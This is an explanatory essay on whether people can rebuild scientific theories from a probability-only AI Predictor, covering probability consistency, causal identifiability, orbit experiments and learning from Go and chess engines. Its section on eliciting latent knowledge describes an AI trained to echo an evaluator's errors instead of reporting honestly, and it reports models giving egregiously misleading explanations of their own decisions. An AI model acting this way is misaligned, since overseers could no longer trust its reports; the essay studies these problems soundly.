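TypeSafe's commercial model Jev is already close to a probability-only interface, since it answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested it on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, a research question about medicine might have the answer "affirmative", "negative" or "inconclusive". The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was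 off by 0.064 on average. In 32 of 480 such pairs, Jev rated both statements above 50% or both below 50%. Its probabilities for the three labels, which should also add up to 1, added up to 1.14 on average.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, did worse. When Li and colleagues used the chance that its answer would begin with "yes" as its probability, the average miss was 0.293, and it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. When they asked it to write out its probabilities, the average miss was 0.122.

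About one pair in 15 was contradictory for Jev, and even that rate would ruin a reconstruction with 8,000 questions if it applied to all of them. But the contradictions occurred mainly where Jev was uncertain, and people also disagree on many of the items. Questions about a theory that the system is sure of should produce fewer contradictions.

The best language models that Potash tested were more consistent. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from what their other answers implied by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. All seven models also did well on the simpler test of whether the probabilities of a set of alternatives add up to 1, typically missing by 0.02 or less. These models may have done better partly because they reasoned before answering, while Li and colleagues had switched off Qwen's reasoning. But longer reasoning didn't seem to help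 further. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while third-place DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900.

Potash's results also suggest a way to catch errors. In every model, the answers with large gaps were two to five times as far from the truth as the consistent ones. Someone rebuilding a theory could ask a few redundant questions at each step and treat a contradiction as a warning. But the gap doesn't show which of the conflicting answers is wrong. For Gemini it was more often the direct answer, and for DeepSeek the one calculated from the parts.

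Answers that are consistent on average can still include a serious error. In one problem about batteries, DeepSeek had to estimate what fraction would keep their capacity if someone charged all of them slowly. The correct answer was 0.605, but DeepSeek gave 0.6735, the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That rate was higher because a larger share of those batteries came from a production line on which slow charging worked well. A user who relied on this answer would have mistaken part of a correlation for an effect of slow charging.

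The search through beginnings also relies on the rule that adding to a claim can't make it more probable. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that three of five models never broke this rule in 50 English test items, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% and Mistral Large in 10%. The same models did much worse when their probabilities should have risen or fallen steadily with a dose, going the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. A user who asked them how an effect depends on the dose might therefore reconstruct a curve with bumps that aren't real.

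The Predictor's planned training against inconsistency may help, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, it may be overconfident on some rare queries. Reconstructing a theory requires thousands of very unusual queries, such as "The 214th token of the shortest correct theory is in the first half of the vocabulary."

### Refusals and the total

The scaffold may also refuse to answer. After a single "noprediction", the user can divide the vocabulary differently and try again, but repeated refusals at the same point would stop the reconstruction. It is hard to say how often this would happen with a dangerous text. The guardrail compares the risk of harm with and without each answer, and one more yes or no about a word may change that risk very little. But every query includes the text so far, so the guardrail could detect dangerous instructions before they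 are complete. It would have little reason to refuse questions about how an ordinary drug works.

Limiting each answer to eight bits therefore limits how fast a user can extract a theory, but not how much of it they can eventually extract. To limit the total, designers would also have to limit the number of questions. With 100 questions, a user could get at most 800 bits, which is more than enough for a causal graph on ten variables but only enough for about 50 tokens at 16 bits each. A 100-question limit would also stop a chemist from using the Predictor to compare a few hundred battery materials.

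## Whether the answers single out one theory

A user could get accurate answers to unlimited questions and still not know which theory is right. A theory is identifiable only if the available answers distinguish it from every rival, and rival theories often predict all the same answers. Sometimes no single theory matches the answers, because they average over several theories or because the network never learned one.

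### Graphs that agree on every observation

In the drug example, the patient records left three causal graphs possible because the protein was active in exactly the patients who took the drug. More varied records would solve that problem but could leave another. Suppose half the patients in a new survey take the drug. The protein is active in 90% of the patients who take it and 10% of those who don't. The symptom is gone in 80% of patients with an active protein and 20% of those without. Among patients with the same protein activity, the symptom is gone equally often with or without the drug.

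These figures fit the chain, drug → protein → symptom. They fit the reverse chain, symptom → protein → drug, equally well. Perhaps recovery activates the protein, and doctors prescribe the drug to patients whose protein is active. Both graphs give the same share of patients who take the drug, have an active protein and have lost the symptom:

- Chain: 0.5 take the drug × 0.9 of those have an active protein × 0.8 of those have recovered = 0.36
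- Reverse chain: 0.5 have recovered × 0.8 of those have an active protein × 0.9 of those take the drug = 0.36

The two graphs also give the same probabilities for the other seven combinations, so a survey of a million patients wouldn't distinguish them. A third graph, in which the protein affects both the drug and the symptom, gives the same probabilities too.

Statisticians call such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class. The 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 of these groups.

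| Number of arrows | Graphs | Groups | How they divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The graph is alone |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | One group for each pair of variables, with both directions in it |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | Three groups of three graphs, and three graphs alone |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | All six are together |

In the three two-arrow graphs that are alone, both arrows point at the same variable, as in "rain → wet grass ← sprinkler". Rain and the sprinkler may be unrelated in general, but once someone knows the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. No other graph with two arrows produces that pattern.

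Knowing the order of events helps a lot. Eight graphs fit the order drug, protein, symptom, and no two of them are in the same group. But a blood test may measure hundreds of proteins at once without showing which changed first.

### Asking about interventions

An observational question is about patients who happen to take the drug, while an interventional question is about what would happen if researchers gave it to patients chosen at random. The researchers' choice replaces whatever normally determines who takes the drug, so any arrow pointing at the drug no longer applies. The three graphs that implied the same survey answers imply different answers to the interventional question.

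| Probability that the symptom disappears | Drug → protein → symptom | Drug ← protein → symptom | Symptom → protein → drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient happens to take the drug | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Researchers give the drug at random | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Researchers activate the protein at random | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The 0.74 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2. Under the second and third graphs, the drug has no effect on the symptom, so half the patients recover, as in the whole survey. The two interventions together identify the graph.

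Users of the Predictor must therefore word their queries carefully, since "the patient took the drug" and "researchers gave the patient the drug at random" can lead to different answers. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer interventional questions about the release of its own predictions. They suggest training it on interventional statements generated from small causal graphs.

However, asking the Predictor about an experiment can't replace running it. If the Predictor has learned only from the survey and considers the three graphs equally likely, its answer to the question about giving the drug at random is (0.74 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.58. That number reflects the Predictor's uncertainty, and someone has to run the trial to reduce it. If 74 of 100 randomly chosen patients recovered, the result would be about 160,000 times as probable under the chain as under either of the other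 graphs, and the Predictor could use it in later answers.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that for almost every causal model, another model gives the same probabilities for all observations but a different effect for some intervention. Observations can still settle the effects of interventions if we add assumptions, such as a known order of events and no hidden causes.

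The theorem has a second step, from interventions to what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose that in a large trial, half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone else ill. Both theories predict 50% recovery in each arm of the trial. But for a patient who recovered on the drug, the first theory implies that they would have recovered without it, and the second implies that they would have stayed ill. Repeating the trial won't show which theory is right if the researchers can't find any characteristic that separates the two kinds of patient.

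### How many experiments a graph takes

When experiments can identify the graph, few may be needed. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, and in the worst case necessary, if each experiment can randomize any number of variables at once, independently of each other. If each experiment can randomize only one variable, the number is N − 1. For 1,024 variables, that means 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

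For example, four experiments can determine the arrows among eight variables numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomizes the four variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomizes one of them and leaves the other alone. If the two remain directly related in that experiment, the arrow must come from the randomized one. The fourth experiment randomizes nothing, so it reveals the arrows that randomization cut in the others.

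Randomizing 512 variables at once is rarely practical. If at most eight can be randomized at a time, the formula Eberhardt and colleagues give yields 319 experiments for 1,024 variables. They also assume no hidden variables, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the sample. A gut bacterium that nobody has listed would violate the first assumption. The count also leaves out how many patients each experiment needs to estimate many probabilities well.

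A user could run the same series of experiments as queries if the Predictor could already predict their results accurately. Each experiment would take many queries, because its result is a table of probabilities.

### Two laws with the same orbit

Equations can be as hard to tell apart as graphs. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) compare two laws for an object circling a fixed centre: an inverse-square law, like gravity, in which the pull weakens with the square of the distance, and a spring-like law, in which it grows in proportion to the distance. They choose units in which both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1. An object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under both laws, so even an endless, perfect recording of its motion could not show which law is right.

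Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 does distinguish the two laws. Its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the other law. In Yuan and Liu's example, the predicted positions differ by about 0.14 after 0.4 units of time, and the typical measurement error is 0.1. Choosing the law whose prediction is closer to a single measurement would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Using the average of ten measurements would reduce the error rate to about 1.5%.

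Yuan and Liu prove that, for a wide class of laws, experimenters can recover the right law to any desired accuracy exactly when, for every two different candidates, some permitted experiment gives different results. This condition can fail if nobody knows how strongly a sensor responds to distance, because a large orbit and a weakly responding sensor can produce the same readings as a small orbit and a strongly responding one. Measuring a known length with the same sensor would distinguish the two cases.

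The same limit applies to programs that search for equations. In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) varied only the strength of the driving force in a simple model of the atmosphere, so that the model settled to a fixed point, repeated a cycle or behaved chaotically. Two search programs recovered the equations almost perfectly from the chaotic data and from large cycles. With fixed-point data, the programs did badly even when the researchers gave them only the correct terms to choose from, and more data of the same kind didn't help. In two of five runs on a small cycle, one program predicted new data perfectly with an equation that contained none of the true terms.

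When a user rebuilds a theory from the Predictor's answers, their questions determine what data they have. A user who asks only about ordinary conditions may find a formula that matches every answer but is wrong under other conditions.

### When the answers are an average

Suppose the Predictor has seen only the circular orbit and gives each of Yuan and Liu's laws a probability of 0.5. The user wants to know how strong the pull is at other distances and calculates the expected value from the Predictor's answers.

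| Distance | Inverse-square pull | Spring-like pull | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 3 | 1.56 |

The pull always weakens with distance under the first law and always grows under the second. The average of the two falls until the distance is about 1.26 and then rises. At distance r it is exactly (r + 1/r²)/2, but the Predictor assigns zero probability to this formula being the true law. The average is still useful for decisions, but no one should believe it as a theory.

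In this case, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.5 whether the user asks if the pull at a distance of 2 is greater than 0.5, 1 or 1.5. It evidently considers one low value and one high value possible, with nothing in between, which the average doesn't show.

Yes-or-no outcomes give no such warning one at a time. When a second compound blocked the protein, the Predictor put the chance of recovery at 0.41, and a single theory could have produced that number. A question about two patients reveals the difference. If 41% was the recovery rate under a theory the Predictor was sure of, two unrelated patients would both recover with probability 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17. With the three graphs, the answer is

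0.6 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.24

It is higher because one patient's recovery is evidence for the graphs that favour the other's.

The user can avoid a blend of theories by naming one theory in the context of every query. If x contains "the pull follows the inverse-square law, with strength 1 at distance 1", the answers are 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.11 at the four distances. A second series that names the spring-like law gives the other column. Two more queries give the probability of each law, so the user then has two complete theories and their probabilities. The context has to be specific, because many laws fit "the pull weakens with distance" and the Predictor would average over all of them.

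A user who doesn't know what either theory is can sometimes single one out by putting one of its predictions in x. If x includes an initial acceleration of 0.25 for an object released at a distance of 2, only the inverse-square law fits, and the answer for a distance of 3 is 0.11.

A guardrail may reject the query if the named theory is almost certainly false, as Newton's theory of gravity is. The user can still ask what Newton's equations predict, because that question is about a calculation and has a definite answer whether or not the theory is true.

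### The orbit experiment

Naming a theory helps only if the network's answers depend on theories. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned the law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were very accurate, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

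Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, on examples of the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had based its earlier predictions on Newton's law, it should have learned to predict the forces easily. They used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces it predicted in each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas were all different and all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three didn't include the distance.

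The search for formulas did not cause the failure. The researchers gave a very simple program the true masses, positions and velocities and had it estimate each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search found Newton's law from its estimates in all five samples.

A similar test with the board game Othello suggests that networks may instead learn only as much about the board as they need to predict legal moves. Researchers took networks that had learned to predict these moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones.

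One objection to the orbit experiment is that part of Newton's formula can't be worked out from the orbits. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet and one ten times as heavy follow the same path around a sun. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two correct forces from every system in the test, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the formula they got from it, m₁/e^r, was also wrong.

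In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate representation of distance, it couldn't have calculated a force that depends on distance.

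Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks more robust. The networks learned different things depending on how much of the orbit they were given. A network given only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly, and the researchers could read the force from its internal activity. A network given 100 positions represented the force less well but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. In effect, the first network had learned something like Newton's theory and the second something like Kepler's. The second made better long-range predictions, so choosing the more accurate predictor would have meant choosing the network that represented Newton's force less well.

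These results also have limits. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the original task. Their networks don't output an equation, and the researchers found the force because they knew to look for it.

A user can sometimes supply the missing step. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained on simulated orbits learned frequencies that are inversely proportional to the orbit's size to the power of 1.4991, close to the 1.5 in Kepler's third law. For circular orbits, acceleration is proportional to the orbit's size times the square of the frequency, so it is inversely proportional to distance to the power of about 1.998. This is almost exactly the inverse-square law, and it rules out the spring-like law, under which all orbits take the same time. But the derivation relies on physics that the user already knows.

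Vafa and colleagues' first network is evidence against a strong version of LawZero's claim that accurate and efficient prediction requires general principles. Liu and colleagues' networks fit a weaker version, since an ellipse is also a general principle, though not the one that explains the orbit. Bengio and colleagues also require the Predictor to use the same causal mechanisms for future events as for similar past ones, which would rule out a different law of gravity for each sample. No one yet knows how well training can enforce this. The Predictor would have a clear advantage over all these networks because its training data would include texts that state Newton's law, not only numbers, so it could at least assign a probability to the law as a statement.

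Once a system states its law, people can see which part is wrong. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) grades the laws that AI agents write for simulated worlds. In one world, an agent correctly reported that the force between objects was proportional to 1/r but missed a constant northward pull on everything. The agent scored 4 out of 10, and the grader could identify the missing pull.

### Questions about hidden variables

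Even with a perfect predictor, a user cannot identify some hidden quantities. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a simulated world in which two bodies carry hidden charges that affect their motion only through their product. Charges of 2 and 6 produce the same motion as charges of 3 and 4. A user can learn that the product is 12, but cannot learn the individual charges from any question about the motion of these two bodies.

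In other cases the AI knows the hidden fact, but it is hard to get an honest report of it. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021, where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask.

Suppose developers train an AI to say whether a patient's gut contains the bacterium that activates the drug. They can't measure the bacterium, so an expert grades the answers, and the expert happens to be right about every patient in the training data. The training results then fit two policies, just as the survey fitted both the chain and its reverse. The AI would get full marks whether it reported what it considers most likely or what the expert would say. The two policies differ only for new patients, such as those with a rare strain that the expert always misses.

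Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this in two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Every AI that performs as well as possible then reproduces the evaluator's judgments, including the mistakes, instead of answering honestly. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable AIs may then produce the one that imitates the evaluator.

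The second theorem shows that a risk exists, but not how large it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that favor one kind of AI, for example by examining its internal activity. The setting is idealized. The AI and its users share the same list of variables and a language that refers to them without ambiguity. Questions are only about the values of variables, not about causal structure, and the AI answers with its single best guess rather than a probability. Friedl and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers does encourage honesty wherever people can check the answers.

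They write that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Questions about theories look especially exposed, because nobody directly observes that a theory is true. The theorems don't cover questions about causal structure as such. But LawZero treats each causal model as a variable that is true or false, so the theorems might apply to those questions if the users and the system shared that variable.

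LawZero replies that no expert grades the statement "the bacterium is present", because the Predictor keeps it separate from records of what experts claimed. Bengio and colleagues argue that the statement's meaning comes from everything it helps to explain, including measurements, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and claims by many different people. The same words name both the fact and the content of the claim, so a single shared meaning is the shortest way to account for all of this. A distorted meaning would take extra bits to describe and would have to offset them by explaining the data better.

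Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but many ulcers turned out to come from a bacterium, and antibiotics cured them. Suppose the Predictor took "bacteria cause ulcers" to mean "experts say that bacteria cause ulcers". The statement would then be false for 1970 and true for 2000, and it couldn't explain why a patient in 1970 recovered after taking antibiotics for something else. The ordinary meaning explains recoveries in both years. Data help to separate the two meanings whenever measurements have shown that experts were wrong.

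This gives LawZero a way around the second theorem, because a preference for short descriptions can favour one system over another that is equally capable. It is uncertain whether it favours the honest one. Most of the data are records of what people said, so a meaning tied to expert opinion might be easy to learn, and it would fit the data just as well in fields where nobody has yet found the experts' mistakes. The first theorem suggests another weak point. LawZero's designers may enter some scientific statements as facts, and if they regularly entered a certain kind of false belief, accurate training would teach it to the Predictor.

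Bengio and colleagues treat the argument about meaning as an assumption to test, and propose checking whether answers stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and whether the Predictor treats a claim differently from a report that somebody made it. A user could apply the second test to a theory by asking for the probability that it is true and the probability that most experts accept it. If the two numbers were always the same, even for theories that experts later gave up, the Predictor would probably be reporting opinion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They say their safety guarantees don't depend on solving it, but a scientist who wants to learn a new theory from the Predictor needs it solved, at least for the statements that make up the theory.

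## What people learn from answers without explanations

Someone who never gets a theory out of the Predictor may still learn from its answers. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. Since 2017, professionals have been able to train with engines, programs that play far better than any human. Engines show how likely each player is to win, which moves look promising and what might follow, but they give no reasons.

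### Watching an engine or questioning it

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. For the next 19 months, other players could study the moves AlphaGo had made but couldn't ask about any others. Leela Zero, a free engine that anyone could run, appeared in October 2017. With the tools that followed, players could enter a position from one of their own games, see the win probability for each promising move, and try a different move to see how much it would lower their chance of winning.

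In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used the two dates to test which kind of access helped. They collected 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, Leela Zero estimated the player's probability of winning after that move and after the engine's preferred move. If these were 52% and 55%, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

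AlphaGo's victory hardly changed this loss. It fell clearly after the release of Leela Zero, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. It did not visibly fall between moves 51 and 140, when the stones interact in more complicated ways and games have less in common.

Military service provides a partial check on whether players just needed 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months and can do little Go training during that time. The researchers compared players who were serving when the engines became available with players who weren't. After Leela Zero came out, the players with access reduced the points they lost through their early moves by 0.28 more than the others did. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, the difference was only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Service alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since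 it had no significant effect on players who served in 2015. But the players in the military probably also missed conversations in which others worked out what the new moves meant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the engine's output from the effect of what people said about it.

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the AI's reasoning rather than only its actions. "Reasoning" is a generous term here, because the tools showed more probabilities and more moves but gave no reasons in words. The main change was that players could ask about any position they liked, which users of the Predictor can also do. This is good evidence that probabilities are enough, at least for making better decisions.

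### Playing Go with the Predictor

A Go player who had only the Predictor could reproduce most of what a Go engine shows. The board has 361 points, so the player could ask how likely Black is to win after a stone is placed on each free point, and pick the point with the highest probability. Working out ten moves this way would take at most about 3,600 questions. But this works only because the rules of Go supply a complete list of possible moves, and a search for theories usually has no complete list of candidates.

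Eight-bit answers would also be rather coarse, since neighbouring ones are about 0.39 percentage points apart. A quarter of the professionals' moves lowered the chance of winning by no more than that compared with the engine's choice, so the Predictor would often give the same number for both moves. The player could magnify small differences by asking about many games at once. Suppose Black would win 52% of games after one move and 52.3% after another. The probability that Black wins at least 5,215 of 10,000 such games is about 39% after the first move and 62% after the second.

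What people learn also depends on which quantity the machine reports. In Lantz's *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse explains that players find the engine KataGo more useful for study than its predecessors because it estimates the final score as well as the probability of winning, and people judge a game by counting points. A win probability of 99% could mean a lead of 10 points or 30. A user of the Predictor could recover the score by asking whether Black will win by more than 10 points, then by more than 20, and so on. Go players know to ask about the score, but in a new field of science it may not be obvious which quantity to ask about.

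### Memorized moves or something more general

Go players might improve just by memorizing the moves an engine rates highest. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for signs of this in 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. Move quality, as measured by KataGo, changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

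Players also made novel moves earlier in the game. A game's novel move is the first one that makes its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the data. Before the engines, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which almost closed the gap.

Three further tests count against pure memorization:

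- About 40% of all the moves matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the other 60% rose too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players still improved between moves 21 and 50.
- When an opponent departed from the engine's preferred sequence, the player's next move was also better than it would have been before 2016.

The size of the improvement is disputed. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player and blogger TuesdayBornWhale (2025) interprets the same data as showing that engines have had a minimal effect on human performance. But each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 points of win probability against an opponent who hasn't improved.

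Another worry is that players may score higher just for imitating the style of the engine that grades them. The 2020 study by Shin and colleagues partly answers this. In games between humans, winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move and losers lost 3.88, so the engine's grades are related to winning. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analyzed a separate set of 749,190 moves and also found that players made better moves after a strong engine arrived. The gains were again largest early in the game, and players' moves became closer to the engine's suggestions.

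A player can make better moves in new positions without being able to explain them. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a chess forum post by Graham, quotes an article reporting that one top professional learns from AI by developing a gut feeling rather than by reasoning through each move. In the same article, Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says the best players still haven't worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves.

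Morse is more optimistic about at least one principle. Go players used to learn standard opening sequences and usually played them to the end, but engines often stop partway through and play elsewhere. According to Morse, people at first expected to copy the engines' new sequences, but mainly learned that a player can interrupt any sequence if the rest of the board justifies it. People learned this general idea from engines that had never stated it, and they can put it into words and use it in positions they have never seen.

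Such ideas may have left a trace in how professionals now play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measure the "tension" of a position, which is high when many groups of stones depend on one another, so that one move can affect several fights. They analyzed about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980. Tension rose, and after 2016 it came close to the level in games between engines. General improvement can't explain this, because stronger amateurs play with less tension than weaker ones. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't have started it.

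Memorization also helps. In 2026 the world's best Go player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against KataGo with a head start worth about 18 points. Shin lost the first and won the other two. In the second game, KataGo began one of the most complicated known sequences, and according to Morse, Shin played it perfectly by remembering answers he had learned from KataGo.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

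In the Go studies, players chose what to ask. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead looked inside the chess engine AlphaZero for ideas that people might not have, then tried to teach people those ideas. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity associated with a particular plan. They kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each concept.

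Four grandmasters, all among the world's strongest players, took part in three stages. First, they chose a move in each of several positions, four for every concept. Next, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it was AlphaZero's move. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of right answers:

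| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and one player improved by only one position. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't tell how much practice alone would have helped. The new positions may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to expect strange moves, without learning the concepts behind them.

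The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to threaten something else, which would tempt the opponent to advance a pawn, and only then moved it to the same square. After seeing only AlphaZero's moves and the continuation, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn would be a weakness and make the opponent's main plan less effective. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

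The lessons did not always work. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position at the first stage but missed the right move in a position with the same concept at the third. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes at the final stage and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that these players may have learned the concept but trusted their familiar strategies more.

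Like users of the Predictor, the grandmasters received no explanation in words. But they did get moves and, more importantly, well-chosen positions, which the researchers could select only by examining the network's internal activity. A doctor with the Predictor would have to find instructive cases another way. The doctor could write down a probability of recovery for each of 200 patients, compare these with the Predictor's answers, and study the patients where the two differ most. These cases would show where the doctor has something to learn, but they might involve several unfamiliar ideas at once, whereas the grandmasters saw four examples of one idea together.

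People also need enough background to work out the reasons behind examples. A chess grandmaster already knows why a weak pawn matters, so a beginner who saw the same moves would probably learn much less. In a new field of science, everyone may lack this background.

### Explaining findings to a novice

None of these studies compares people who got answers with people who got explanations. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how useful an explanation is, using language models in place of people. One model, the scientist, runs experiments in a simulated world and writes a short explanation of its findings. A second model, the novice, reads the explanation and predicts the results of new experiments without having seen the earlier ones. Smaller prediction errors indicate a better explanation. The explanation's length is limited so that the scientist can't copy out all the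 data.

The ten simulated worlds include the spread of a disease, the populations of predators and prey, and a person choosing between money now and more money later. Suppose this person values $100 that arrives in 20 days as much as $50 today, and $100 that arrives in 60 days as much as $25 today. A novice who learns only these two facts has to guess what $100 in 180 days is worth to the person today. A better explanation would be that the person divides any future sum by 1 + 0.05 × the delay in days. The novice could then calculate the answer, which is $10.

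Gandhi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they did poorly at both choosing experiments and finding theories. Larger models did better. Having a model write a statistical program and fit it to the data before explaining its findings didn't reliably help. All six models are now far behind the best ones, so we can learn little from these results about how well current systems can explain a discovery.

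Researchers could apply the method to the Predictor by giving one group of novices a page of its answers and another group a page of explanation, then asking both about new cases. The difference in their errors would show what users lose when they get only probabilities. People could replace the novices, though the result might then depend on how much they already knew.

### Explanations of a model's own answers

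Other researchers have asked whether explanations of a model's answers help an observer predict its answers to new questions. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two small language models, which answered yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. GPT-4 then predicted the models' answers to new questions after seeing ten similar questions that they had already answered, with or without explanations of those answers. On average, no type of explanation improved its predictions, including explanations that the models wrote themselves.

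*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In a typical pair, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Five other models then predict its decision about a second patient, who differs from the first in at most two respects. They predict once without the explanation and once with it.

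The researchers report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The gains in the study ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote the explanations, which meant accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. But apart from their dates, the two studies differ in that Mayne and colleagues used much stronger models, and their explanations were about a case very similar to the one the observers had to predict.

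Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call egregiously misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, a car could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would continue again.

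A person who gets only probabilities can't be misled in this way, but also doesn't benefit from the other explanations. One compromise is to have the Predictor output only probabilities and let a different model explain its answers. Mayne and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing a model's own explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Models that gave the answers | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
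|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers emphasize that a model's own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that it has some information about itself that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. If the same were true of the Predictor, a separate program could provide most of what an explanation adds.

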